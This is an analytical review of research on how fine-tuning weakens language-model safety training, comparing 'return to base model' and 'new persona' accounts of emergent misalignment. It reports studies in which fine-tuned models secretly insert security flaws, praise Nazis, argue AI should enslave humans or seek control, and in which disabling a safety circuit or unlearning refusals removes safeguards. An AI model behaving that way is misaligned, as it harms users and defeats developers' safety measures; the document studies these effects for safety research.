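Different prompts might produce distinct activation patterns even if the weight changes overlap. Ponkshe and colleagues recorded activations for 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful text, and compared the main directions of variation in each set. The two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems, and in some models they overlapped less. Replacing the mathematics problems with harmless prompts from a refusal dataset gave similar results.

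They take this as evidence that models have no separate region for harmful content. I think that claims too much, because two groups can vary in the same directions and still be easy to tell apart. For example, two sets of points on a graph could both spread widely from left to right, with every point in one set slightly above the horizontal axis and every point in the other slightly below it. Their main directions would be almost identical, so the overlap would be close to 1, but a straight line would separate them perfectly. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* showed that simple classifiers can pick out harmful requests from activations, even in models whose refusals had weakened.

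A search for main directions can miss the difference between harmful and harmless text. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), which presents a method for protecting guard models (classifiers that screen text for harm), computes the difference between average activations on the two kinds of text. Before extracting the main directions, it adds up to 32 copies of that difference, each amplified fivefold, so that the difference will dominate them. This step would be unnecessary if the difference were already the largest source of variation.

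Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find single directions in a given model that control refusal. They dispute the stronger claim that one stable set of directions encodes only safety and that developers can protect it without impairing learning. The activation experiment is evidence against a version of that claim in which safety dominates the model's activity, but it provides little evidence about whether there is a small but reliable difference.

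### Reversing a small part of the instruct shift

The same limitation applies to the weights. *LSSF* (2026) assumes, without measuring it, that fine-tuning is a sum of three changes: a shift towards the new task, a reversal of a low-rank safety component, and a remainder. This assumption is compatible with a cosine near zero.

Suppose that the safety component is 1% as long as the whole instruct shift and at right angles to the rest of it. A fine-tuning run reverses that component completely, and its other changes are all at right angles to the instruct shift. If the fine-tuning shift is 17% as long as the instruct shift, its cosine with the reversed instruct shift is

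$$\frac{0.01^{2}}{0.17\times 1}\approx 0.0006.$$

This cosine is the same size as the one Yang and colleagues measured, even though fine-tuning in this example has undone all of the safety training. If their values are signed, their cosine has the opposite sign, but the sign in this example would flip if the other changes from fine-tuning tended even slightly to continue the instruct shift. Near-orthogonality therefore rules out a return to the base model's weights, but it doesn't rule out a return to the base model's behavior on safety alone.

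Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments on the instruct shift would probably miss such a component too, because in the example it makes up only 0.01% of the shift's squared length and could easily fall outside the main directions. Their safety-tuned models are a better test, since safety should account for more of the shift in those models, though not all of it.

Springer and colleagues give another reason to be cautious when interpreting right angles. They argue that safety depends on a small set of very sensitive weight directions, and that training on an unrelated task hardly moves the weights along these directions at first. They prove that, under their assumptions, continued training still damages safety. An early measurement would therefore be falsely reassuring, because it would show an update at right angles to the sensitive directions.

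#### Attempts to isolate safety

Some recent work finds small parts of a model on which safety depends. *SafeSeek* (2026) identified a sparse circuit, a small subset of the model's components, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Disabling it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9% but left general abilities largely intact. This is evidence against the idea that safety is inseparable from everything else the model has learned.

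But a part of the model that refusals need may not be the only one, and safety training may not have created it. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) searched for safety regions using several datasets and found that they didn't converge on the same weights. It also points out that a model has to understand a harmful request before it can refuse it, so refusal must rely on some of the same parts of the model as ordinary comprehension. Both findings can be true if refusals depend on several parts of the model, a small change to any of them would break refusals, and different datasets identify different parts. Fine-tuning could then break refusals by changing any one of these parts, without reversing the changes that safety training made.

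How separate safety looks may also depend on how developers trained it. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared safety updates with the main directions of the model's existing weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1 when the safety training used LoRA and generally above 0.4 when it changed all the weights. Ponkshe and colleagues trained all the weights, which may partly explain why safety and mathematics were so hard to separate in their models. Companies' own safety training usually changes all the weights too, so the setting Ponkshe and colleagues used is more realistic for an instruct model that users later fine-tune.

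To test whether harmful fine-tuning reverses a small safety component, researchers would need the *signed* cosine between the harmful update and a weight shift caused by little except safety training, with a matched benign run for comparison. Ponkshe and colleagues trained most of the models needed for this test, but the overlap they report ignores sign.

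## What the comparison of internal activations shows

The best evidence that fine-tuning takes a model back towards an earlier state comes from activations. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* reports a cosine of 0.65 between the drift in a model's activations and a direction that points back to earlier training, after only 20 steps on harmless data. This can be true of the same model whose harmful weight updates are almost exactly at right angles to the instruct shift. Whether the cosine supports the idea of a return depends on where that direction leads and how easily unrelated training would produce a cosine as high.

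### A direction that points back

The paper's idea is that early training settles a model's activations into a dominant region, alignment moves them only a short way out, and the influence of early training pulls them back. This is meant to explain the loss of safety, and also why harmless fine-tuning can restore capabilities that developers had trained a model to lose.

To test this, the experimenters use the model's training history to define a reversion direction, which points from the aligned model towards a "witness" of the dominant region. "Witness" is the abstract's term, apparently for a stand-in for a region that can't be observed directly. It is unclear from the abstract which checkpoint serves as the witness. If it is the base model, the reversion direction is the instruct shift with its sign reversed, and the experiment directly tests for a return to the base model. If it is a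 later checkpoint, such as a model with instruction tuning but no safety training, the same cosine would indicate the partial reversal discussed earlier, a return to a helpful assistant that had never learned to refuse.

The cosine between the drift and the reversion direction was already 0.43 after the first update, and it was 0.65 at step 100. The reversion direction accounted for about 18% of the drift's squared length after the first update and 42% at steps 20 and 100. After one batch of data, a model has barely begun to learn its new task, so the early rise looks more like a general response to further training than an effect of that task.

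If the witness is the base model, a cosine of 0.65 means the model ended up closer to its base version unless its drift was more than 1.3 times as long as the instruct shift, which is unlikely in 100 steps. The change may have been small, though. If the drift was a tenth as long as the instruct shift, the model went 6.5% of the way back to the base version.

#### Is 0.65 high?

The experimenters compared the cosine with those of random directions at 24 combinations of training run and step, and it exceeded the 99th percentile of the random cosines every time. That threshold is low, only about 0.04 in a layer with 4,096 activations.

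As with weights, unrelated changes in activations can share a few strong directions, such as those for topic, tone or format. If the drift and the reversion direction both lay mostly within the same ten dimensions, a cosine of 0.43 would be ordinary for unrelated changes, and 0.65 would be about two standard deviations from zero. The 24 comparisons are also not independent, because a run that has shifted in some direction by one step will usually still be shifted that way a few steps later.

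The blocking test described earlier, which cut harmfulness from 19.0% (± 4.0) to 8.5% (± 1.5), is better evidence. The share of the increase in harmfulness that the block prevented depends on how harmful the model was before fine-tuning. It would be three quarters if the model started at 5%, or a little over half if it started near zero.

However, blocking a direction that accounts for 42% of the squared drift is a heavy restriction, and it might reduce harm wherever that direction points. A fair control would block another direction that accounts for as much of the drift but doesn't lead back to earlier training.

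The paper claims only that the reversion direction is a "causally relevant mediator" of *early* reversion in its own setup. It doesn't present this direction as the only one that matters for safety, and it acknowledges that the dominant region is not directly observed. It leaves open what happens in longer runs and what causes the harm that remains after blocking.

### What assistant training changes in the activations

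To tell whether fine-tuning returns a model's activations to their base-model state, we need to know how assistant training changed them. In Olmo 3, most of the change seems to come with SFT. Researchers computed the direction from the average activation on harmless text to the average on harmful text at each of 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The directions fell into three groups: one from early and middle pretraining, one from late pretraining and the base model, and one from the SFT, DPO and final instruct models. The largest shift came between the base model and the SFT model, and it largely persisted through the later stages. A fine-tuning run that reversed this shift in Olmo 3 would therefore mostly undo the effects of SFT, and few of the effects of RLHF or DPO.

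The researchers also found that these directions separated harmful from harmless text very well even in a model with almost no training, because the two sets of prompts used different words. With better-matched prompts, the directions did little better than chance in that model. A high classifier score is therefore weak evidence that a model represents harm, unless the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones.

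Assistant training can rearrange activations differently in different models. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divides the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B into regions and looks for regions that contain only harmful or only harmless prompts. Both base models already separated some harmful prompts by topic, though not cleanly. Instruction tuning then gathered Gemma's harmful prompts into a few large regions and split the harmless ones finely, while in Llama it separated the harmful prompts more finely. A return to the base model's activations would therefore look different in the two families, so evidence of it in one wouldn't apply to the other.

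#### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a broader part of the instruct shift, the character that the model plays. Several of them work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each model's activations over its answers in each role. The assistant axis is the direction from the average of these role activations to the model's average activation when it answers as itself.

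This axis seems to exist before assistant training. When the Gemma base model processed the instruct model's answers, the roles differed along nearly the same main directions as in the instruct model. Some agreement was expected because both models were reading the same text. But Lu and colleagues also added the axis from the instruct models to the activations of two base models. When asked to continue "My job is to", the base models then wrote more often as therapists or consultants and less often described a religious or spiritual purpose.

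They conclude that post-training steers a model towards one region of an existing space of characters but "only loosely tethers" it there. By contrast, in the Llama model that Du and colleagues examined, the refusal directions of the base and instruct versions had very little in common. Assistant training may therefore select from characters learned in pretraining but create more of the refusal mechanism, although the two studies used different models and methods.

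Instruct models pushed away from the assistant end of this axis take on other identities rather than reverting to the base model. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, Qwen claimed to be a person with years of work experience, and stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. A base model has no default character, and its position on the axis depends on the text it is continuing.

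Models can also move along the axis without any training. They drifted away from the assistant end during conversations about a user's emotional troubles or about their own nature, and stayed near it when helping with code. In a separate test in which Qwen first played a role, the further its answer lay from the assistant end, the more often it then answered a harmful request (the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52 across the models). Since a model can move this way and become less safe while its weights stay the same, a similar movement in a fine-tuned model isn't enough to conclude that training reversed anything.

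### Movement away from refusal

A narrower approach is to measure movement along a direction that separates refusing from complying. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for models trained to reason at length in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 instruct models on 10,000 worked solutions in mathematics, code and general reasoning, with no harmful content. To find this safety direction, they paired each of 520 harmful prompts with a refusal and with a compliant answer, ran both versions through the original instruct model, and subtracted the average activations for the compliant answers from those for the refusals. Displacement is the change in activations along that direction, and it is negative when the model moves away from refusal.

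| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers before training | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Harmful answers after training | 20.3% | 25.3% |
| Average displacement | −0.01 | −7.08 |
| Correlation with loss of safety, across prompts | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Harmful answers after training with a penalty on displacement | 10.0% | 11.3% |

Zhu and colleagues report that prompts pushed further from refusal lost more safety. (By their definitions, a positive correlation between displacement and rising harmfulness would mean the opposite, so they presumably reversed one of the signs.) The relation is real, but displacement accounts for only about 23% of the variation in rank between prompts in the smaller model and 8% in the larger one.

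Only the larger model's activations shifted consistently away from refusal. In the smaller model, some layers shifted away from refusal and others towards it, and the shifts nearly cancelled out. Both models lost about the same amount of safety, so a consistent shift away from refusal can't fully explain the loss.

Penalising displacement during training restored safety in both models. In the smaller model, a penalty on seven layers removed the displacement in those layers but didn't improve safety, because later layers still moved as much as before. Safety recovered only when the penalty covered 14 layers. In the larger model, five layers were enough, but the penalty also made the model use extended reasoning less often. Its harmful answers had been concentrated in responses with extended reasoning, so part of the recovery may have come from the model not learning this new style.

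The effect also did not appear in many of the settings tried. Tests with a larger Qwen model, a Gemma model, a Ministral model and a different mathematics dataset all failed to meet the team's criterion that safety must fall while reasoning holds up.

#### Where in the prompt the change occurs

The results depend heavily on where researchers read the activations. In a chat model's input, the template's tokens follow the user's request. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* measures how well the activations at the end of each part separate harmful from harmless requests. The team trained linear probes, which score activations along a single direction, on the original chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions.

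At the last token of the request, the separation between harmful and harmless requests in every fine-tuned model was 97% to 113% of its original size. At the last token of the template, just before the answer begins, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the separation, while the others kept a median of 87%. The activations for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless requests, which had stayed in place. Models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen more kept less of the separation (rank correlation −0.87).

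As a control, which most other studies lack, the team also trained a probe to detect whether a request was longer than usual, a property unrelated to harm. At the template's last token, the probe's separation fell to 72% in models that still refused and to 58% in models that refused less. Fine-tuning therefore disturbs the activations at this position in general, and the loss of the harmfulness signal is in addition to that disturbance.

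The drift appears early here too. Runs that ended with weakened refusals had lost half of the original separation at this token after 25 of the 200 steps, which was close to the final loss. By then, compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. The activations therefore changed before most of the behaviour did, as one might expect if the early drift in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* contributes to later harm.

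*DataShield* found that benign fine-tuning raised the score for compliance at the final token of harmful inputs, but also raised the score for perceived harm. The two studies constructed their directions differently, so the slight difference in their results isn't a flat contradiction, but the drift towards the harmless side may depend on how one defines that side.

Neither these probes nor Zhu and colleagues' safety direction uses the base model. Return, overshoot and displacement all predict that activations will move away from refusal when safety falls. To support return, researchers would have to show that the base model's activations lie in the direction of the drift.

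### Why activations can move back when weights don't

Many different weight changes produce the same change in activations, and most of them look nothing like a reversal. Take one weight matrix and one input *x*. If assistant training changed the matrix by A, it changed the output for this input by A*x*. A later update can cancel that exactly:

$$F=-\frac{(Ax)\,x^{\top}}{|x|^{2}},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad Fx=-Ax.$$

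F returns the output for *x* to what it was before assistant training and doesn't change the output for any input at right angles to *x*. If A affects all 4,096 input directions about equally, the cosine between F and −A is 1/√4096, or 0.016, and F reverses only 1/4096 of the weight change. If the model has 200 such matrices and fine-tuning alters just one of them, the cosine over the whole model is about 0.001. That is the same order of magnitude as the 0.0006 measured for harmful updates in Llama 2, even though this matrix's output for *x* has been fully restored. Cancelling A for 100 separate input directions would still reverse only about 2.4% of the weight change in that matrix.

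Training tends to produce updates of this form because the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of terms, each multiplying an error in the output by the input that led to it. An update therefore acts mainly on inputs that occur in the training data. The template's tokens occur in every chat example, which may be why activations change so much more at those tokens than at the end of the request.

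Activations also make unrelated changes look alike. A model the size of Llama-2-7B has almost seven billion weights but only 4,096 activations per layer at each token, which must represent the topic, the language, the format and whatever the model is about to write. Lu and colleagues found that the directions distinguishing one character from another explained 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat answers. Two kinds of training that both alter a model's tone would probably move it along some of those directions, whatever else they changed. A high cosine is therefore weaker evidence of a return toward the base model in activations than in weights. A low cosine in weights is also weaker evidence against such a return than it first appears.

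#### Behaviour that returned without the weights

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, report a case in which behaviour and weights did not change together. The roles are reversed here, because the first change suppressed refusals and later fine-tuning restored many of them. They edited the weights of five instruct models to suppress a refusal direction, which lowered the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. When they then trained the edited models on general instruction data in which roughly 0.1% of the answers were refusals, the rate rose to 61%.

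Glass and colleagues found that fine-tuning did not simply undo the edit, because its update barely pointed back along it, reversing at most 0.79% of the edit in any experiment. Training affected the edited direction almost three times as much as random ones, but in a pattern nearly at right angles to the original weights (a cosine of 0.07). The amount of the edit that was reversed didn't predict how much of the behaviour returned. These runs changed all the weights, so the limited rank of LoRA can't explain why so little of the edit was reversed.

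Glass and colleagues didn't trace how refusals returned, or test whether the recovered refusals still depend on the old activation direction. The edit was also far simpler than the instruct shift. But the result shows that a model can recover most of an earlier behaviour while the weight change that removed it stays almost intact. There is no obvious reason safety couldn't be lost in the same way.

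An aligned model's later layers seem to remain compatible with the base model's activations. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found in six pairs of base and aligned models that these layers can still process the base model's activations and then behave much as the base model would. The pattern of weight changes across layers didn't predict where this happens.

### The comparison still missing

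The evidence that fine-tuning returns a model toward its base model lacks a matched set of fine-tuning runs, some that weaken refusals and some that don't, measured along a direction known to lead to the base model. Without runs that leave refusals intact for comparison, a large drift is weak evidence of return. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable*, even in models that kept refusing, activations at the template's last token moved by a median of 84% of the original distance between harmful and harmless requests.

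Researchers could take one instruct model whose base version is public and fine-tune it separately on Alpaca's original answers, on the model's own answers to the same questions, and on a narrow task that usually doesn't weaken refusals. If the activations drifted towards the base model only in the runs where refusals weakened, that would be good evidence that fine-tuning at least partly returns the model to its base state. If the drift in all three runs had a cosine near 0.65 with the direction towards the base model, drifting back couldn't by itself explain why only some models lose their refusals.

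A base model has had little or no training on the chat template, so its activations at the template's tokens partly reflect unfamiliar input. Some of the difference between the base and instruct models at those tokens will therefore come from the instruct model having learned the format. Running the comparison on plain text as well would show whether a fine-tuned model had moved towards the base model in general, or only at the tokens where assistant training had changed the activations most.

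## Emergent misalignment as lost safety training or as a new persona

In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code also made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. There are two competing explanations. One is that the new training wore away the model's safety training, so the base model's behaviour came back, which would be a form of return. The other is that the model learned to act like a bad character, which would be displacement.

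### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered only with code containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. The team then asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o judge the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original never did. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or argued that AI should enslave humans. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

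Fine-tuning in general is unlikely to be the cause, because control models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. So the flawed code alone isn't enough, and it seems to matter that the assistant added the flaws without telling anyone.

Another control was a "jailbroken" model, trained to comply with harmful requests. It complied with them but didn't give malicious answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code models mostly refused harmful requests but sometimes gave malicious answers to innocent questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found that the insecure-code model still refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 99.0% for the original.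 So if emergent misalignment is lost safety training, the model must have lost something other than refusal, such as honesty or concern for the user.

According to the *Peer Review File*, one of *Nature*'s referees wrote that emergent misalignment "seems to be undoing RLHF or exploiting its brittleness" and later argued that a known refusal direction in activations already explained it. Betley and colleagues replied that refusals protect against malicious users, whereas their models misbehaved with innocent ones. This answers the point about refusals, but testing the suggestion about RLHF requires evidence from inside the models and from models that never had RLHF.

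### The case for lost safety training

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that training on insecure code erodes earlier alignment and that nothing new emerges. Its evidence comes from three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruct model and the instruct model fine-tuned on insecure code.

#### Output probabilities

Giordani first computed the probability each model assigned to a misaligned answer in which an assistant wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The instruct model assigned it a much lower probability than the other two, whose probabilities were similar. After the words "I wish I could", the instruct model strongly favoured words such as "help", while the other two spread their probability more widely, over words that included "control" and "erase".

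Those are single examples, but Giordani also averaged over 400 answers from each of nine datasets. In the table, a log probability closer to zero means that the model gave the text a higher probability, and entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token. The last two columns, calculated from those averages, show how far the insecure-code model had moved from the instruct model's value (0%) toward the base model's (100%).

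| Text | Instruct | Base | Insecure-code model | Way back, log probability | Way back, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (harmless) | −123.9 | −95.3 | −81.9 | 147% | 31% |
| TruthfulQA (true answers) | −77.5 | −43.1 | −33.9 | 127% | 25% |
| Toxic (harmful) | −235.3 | −171.2 | −164.7 | 110% | 32% |
| Toxic QA (harmful) | −711.7 | −626.8 | −635.6 | 90% | 44% |
| Insecure code (training data) | −105.4 | −49.7 | −18.3 | 157% | 29% |

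The same pattern appears on harmless text, as Giordani acknowledges, and it is even stronger there. On the four harmless datasets, the insecure-code model moved 127% to 156% of the way back in log probability, compared with 90% to 120% on the four harmful ones (excluding the insecure code itself). If the training had mainly removed a reluctance to write harmful things, the harmful text should have gained more.

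A more mundane explanation fits better. Assistant training concentrates a model's probability on its own phrasing, so it assigns low probability to almost any text by someone else. Fine-tuning on outside text weakens this preference, which makes both true and toxic answers more likely. A model that had simply returned to its base would also match the base in both log probability and entropy. Instead, the fine-tuned model usually moved past the base in log probability but only about a third of the way back in entropy.

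The comparison also lacks a model trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues tracked the probabilities of misaligned answers while they trained the same Qwen instruct model on secure and on insecure code. These probabilities changed quickly at first in both cases, and the two models diverged clearly only after about 40 steps. Part of what Giordani measured may therefore come from training on any kind of code.

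#### Gradients

The gradient of an example is the direction in which training on it would push the weights. Giordani computed gradients in the instruct model for one weight matrix near the end of the network, using 400 insecure-code examples and 400 "educational" examples, which have the same code in the answers but a user who asks for the flaws. Gradients from the same dataset tended to point in similar directions, while gradients from different datasets were often at right angles or opposed. Giordani takes this as a sign that the two datasets push the model in opposing directions, with one pushing against its alignment.

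The opposition is partly an artefact of the calculation, because Giordani subtracted the overall mean first. If the two groups have mean gradients m₁ and m₂ and are the same size, that leaves

$$m_1-\frac{m_1+m_2}{2}=\frac{m_1-m_2}{2},\qquad m_2-\frac{m_1+m_2}{2}=-\frac{m_1-m_2}{2}.$$

The results are exact opposites whenever the groups differ at all. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, so they point in almost the same direction, but after this subtraction they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. The experiment shows that the model responds differently to the same code depending on who wanted the flaws. Showing that either dataset pushes the weights back towards the base model would also require comparing the gradients with the instruct shift. Giordani calls the evidence suggestive and warns that structural differences between the datasets could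 have produced it.

#### Activations

The activation experiment comes closer to testing whether the insecure-code model returns to the base model, because it uses a direction known to lead there. At each layer, Giordani averaged the activations over the first 64 tokens of the answers and subtracted the base model's average from the instruct model's to get the instruct shift. Giordani then projected all three models' activations onto this shift. In the early layers, the insecure-code model stayed close to the instruct model, but from around layer 30 it drifted towards the base model.

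Giordani considers this the best evidence for erosion, and it does suggest a partial return toward the base model in the later layers. But the instruct shift contains much more than safety, and the drift looked similar on ordinary code and on true answers to factual questions. Giordani argues that alignment affects how the model processes every input, so its erosion should show up everywhere, but so would a change in tone or format. The projection also ignores any movement perpendicular to the instruct shift, however large. And again, there is no model fine-tuned on secure code for comparison. If one drifted just as far without becoming malicious, the drift couldn't explain why the insecure-code model did.

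The last experiment was meant to explain why damage from code spreads to conversation. Giordani found the main directions of the instruct shift on insecure code and on toxic answers, and one direction from each set matched closely. When refusals replaced the toxic answers, the best match had the opposite sign, which Giordani reads as further support. But the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because flipping it along with its paired vector leaves the decomposition unchanged, so a strong negative match means the same as a strong positive one. The direction seems to appear whether the assistant complies or refuses, which makes it less likely to be specific to misalignment.

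Giordani's experiments show that the insecure-code model became more like its base model in some respects, but they don't link this change to the malicious answers.

### The case for a new persona

Emergent misalignment also appears in a model without safety training, which should not happen if it were only the loss of that training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI compared the normal GPT-4o with a "helpful-only" version, whose developers had removed refusals from its training data and then rewarded it for answering every query. They trained both models on wrong answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and both became broadly misaligned to a similar degree.

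In a second test, they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Safety training seems to have given some protection in that case, but if losing it were the whole problem, one would expect the opposite result.

Unlike base models, though, the helpful-only models had still learned to be assistants, and the training on wrong answers could have eroded that. The helpful-only GPT-4o also scored 7% on misalignment before the training on wrong answers, mostly because of a few narrow faults. These results rule out lost refusal training as the sole cause, but not the erosion of assistant training more broadly.

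#### Features for bad characters

Wang and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, and researchers interpret it by looking at the text that activates it most. They trained it on GPT-4o's pretraining data and got about 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on wrong answers, and tested each by adding its direction to the original model's activations.

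Of the ten features that stood out, the most powerful responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. The change was also sometimes visible in the reasoning models' chains of thought. The original o3-mini's chain of thought often referred to the model as ChatGPT, while those of the versions rewarded for bad answers sometimes used another identity, such as a "bad boy" persona.

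The team built an explanation from this. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, some of them nasty. A nasty character is more likely to give bad medical advice, so training can make that advice more probable by strengthening the character. This also brings out the character's opinions about power, money and human beings.

This is displacement, but towards something the model learned in pretraining. A base model can write a villain's lines or a nurse's, depending on the text it is given. A misaligned GPT-4o tends to write like the villain even when nothing in the question calls for one. In that sense, it has moved towards one small part of what the base model could do, not towards the base model's usual behaviour.

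The team looked only at features whose activity had risen, so it could hardly have found anything except an addition. But its steering experiments provide causal evidence, which Giordani's comparisons do not.

#### Different data, different behaviour

The kind of misbehaviour also depends on the training data. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on wrong advice more often gave users harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight behaviours, from deception to sycophancy, in eight open models trained on thirteen datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could show very different mixes of these behaviours.

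If fine-tuning fully returned a model to its base state, the resulting behaviour should be much the same whatever data was used. Partial erosion of the safety training could produce more varied behaviour, since different data might damage different parts of it. The persona account explains the variety among fine-tuned models more naturally, because a sarcastic character and a power-hungry one behave differently.

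#### One shared direction

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) computed a "misalignment direction" for each model by subtracting its average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. The directions were very similar across models trained on different bad data, such as bad advice about medicine or extreme sports. Removing the direction found in one model also reduced misalignment in the others.

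The shared direction is consistent with both a shared persona and erosion, because the models would also move in the same direction if every dataset eroded the same safety training. The cosine between the shared direction and the direction back to the base model, measured in the same layer, would distinguish the two accounts.

Soligo and colleagues also show that such cosines can mislead. They produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which can write to only one direction in its layer. That direction had a cosine of 0.04 with the shared misalignment direction, although the two had similar effects later in the network. Removing the shared direction from the adapter's direction lowered misalignment by 30%, while removing it from all activations at the same layer lowered it by 76%. So most of the effect passed through the shared direction, even though the adapter barely pointed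 along it. Likewise, a low cosine with the direction back to the base model would be weak evidence that fine-tuning had not moved the model back toward it.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a later finding that the broad solution is more stable than a narrow one and reaches a lower training loss. This would help explain why a model learns to behave badly in general when its training data shows only one kind of bad behavior.

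### Losing the assistant and gaining a villain

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up from the same research programme, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the features whose activity *fell* most after training on bad advice. Many of these related to answering questions or giving sensible advice. The feature that fell furthest, which OpenAI called the "assistant persona" feature, responds to instructional web text written in a tone rather like ChatGPT's. In conversations, it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

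Adding this feature back brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, and their answers stayed coherent. This is good evidence for at least the broader form of the erosion account, in which bad-advice training weakens something that makes the model act as an assistant.

The reverse experiment favours the new-persona explanation. Subtracting an assistant feature from the original GPT-4o had only a limited effect in most cases, and subtracting the assistant persona feature made the answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical". If losing the assistant were enough to cause misalignment, these subtractions should have made the model malicious. The toxic persona feature, by contrast, caused misalignment when added and reduced it when subtracted. OpenAI concludes that the bad personas drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it.

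This seems about right, although "adding back" may overstate what the experiment did. OpenAI added the same fixed amount of the feature at every token, rather than restoring the feature to its earlier level in each model. Adding enough of a feature for calm, practical advice might suppress a villainous persona even if losing that feature hadn't helped the persona emerge. To check, researchers could restore exactly the activity each model lost and measure how much misalignment remains.

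The finding also fits Lu and colleagues' work on the assistant axis, where models pushed away from the assistant end often became odd rather than evil. Weakening the assistant persona seems to let the model take on another character, and the training data then influences which one.

### Unlearning refusals in one area

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tried removing safety training directly, without teaching the model anything harmful. They collected the model's own refusals on one topic and trained it to make them less likely, using a training objective that resembles DPO with only the rejected answers. Since the data contained no bad advice and no bad character, any spread to other topics must come from making refusals less likely.

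The table gives refusal rates for the two models the team tested. "Safety" was a set of several hundred harmful requests from public benchmarks.

| Model and topic unlearned | Safety | Cybersecurity | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 94% | 67% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, cybersecurity | 64% | 6% | 94.5% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B, safety | 37% | 10% | 39.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen 7B, original | 98% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
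| Qwen 7B, cybersecurity | 91% | 10% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 7B, safety | 18% | 13% | 62% | 71% |

Unlearning refusals about safety spread widely to other topics, while unlearning them about cybersecurity spread much less. General knowledge hardly changed, so the models hadn't just broken down. Mushtaq and colleagues found that safety overlapped with most of the other topics in Mistral's early activations, whereas cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety. These overlaps match where the refusals disappeared, though only roughly, since only two topics were unlearned.

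The paper calls this spread emergent misalignment, but its tests count refusals, whereas Betley and colleagues tested whether models gave malicious answers to innocent questions. A model that answers more cybersecurity questions after losing its refusals on safety has lost refusals on a wider range of topics. The jailbroken models in Betley and colleagues' study had also lost refusals, and they didn't turn malicious.

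So the experiment supports a narrower claim, that refusals in different areas share some mechanisms and that reversing part of the refusal training can undo much of the rest. Insecure-code training seems to do something else, since it left GPT-4o's refusals almost intact.

### How reliable is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein point out that GPT-4o's rate of emergent misalignment was 20% on the eight questions Betley and colleagues had selected, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

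Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, ranging from 4 to 671 billion parameters, separately on secure and insecure code. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The effect is the secure-code model's average score minus the insecure-code model's. Only two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed a significant effect with both random seeds. Larger models tended to show larger effects (a correlation of 0.67).

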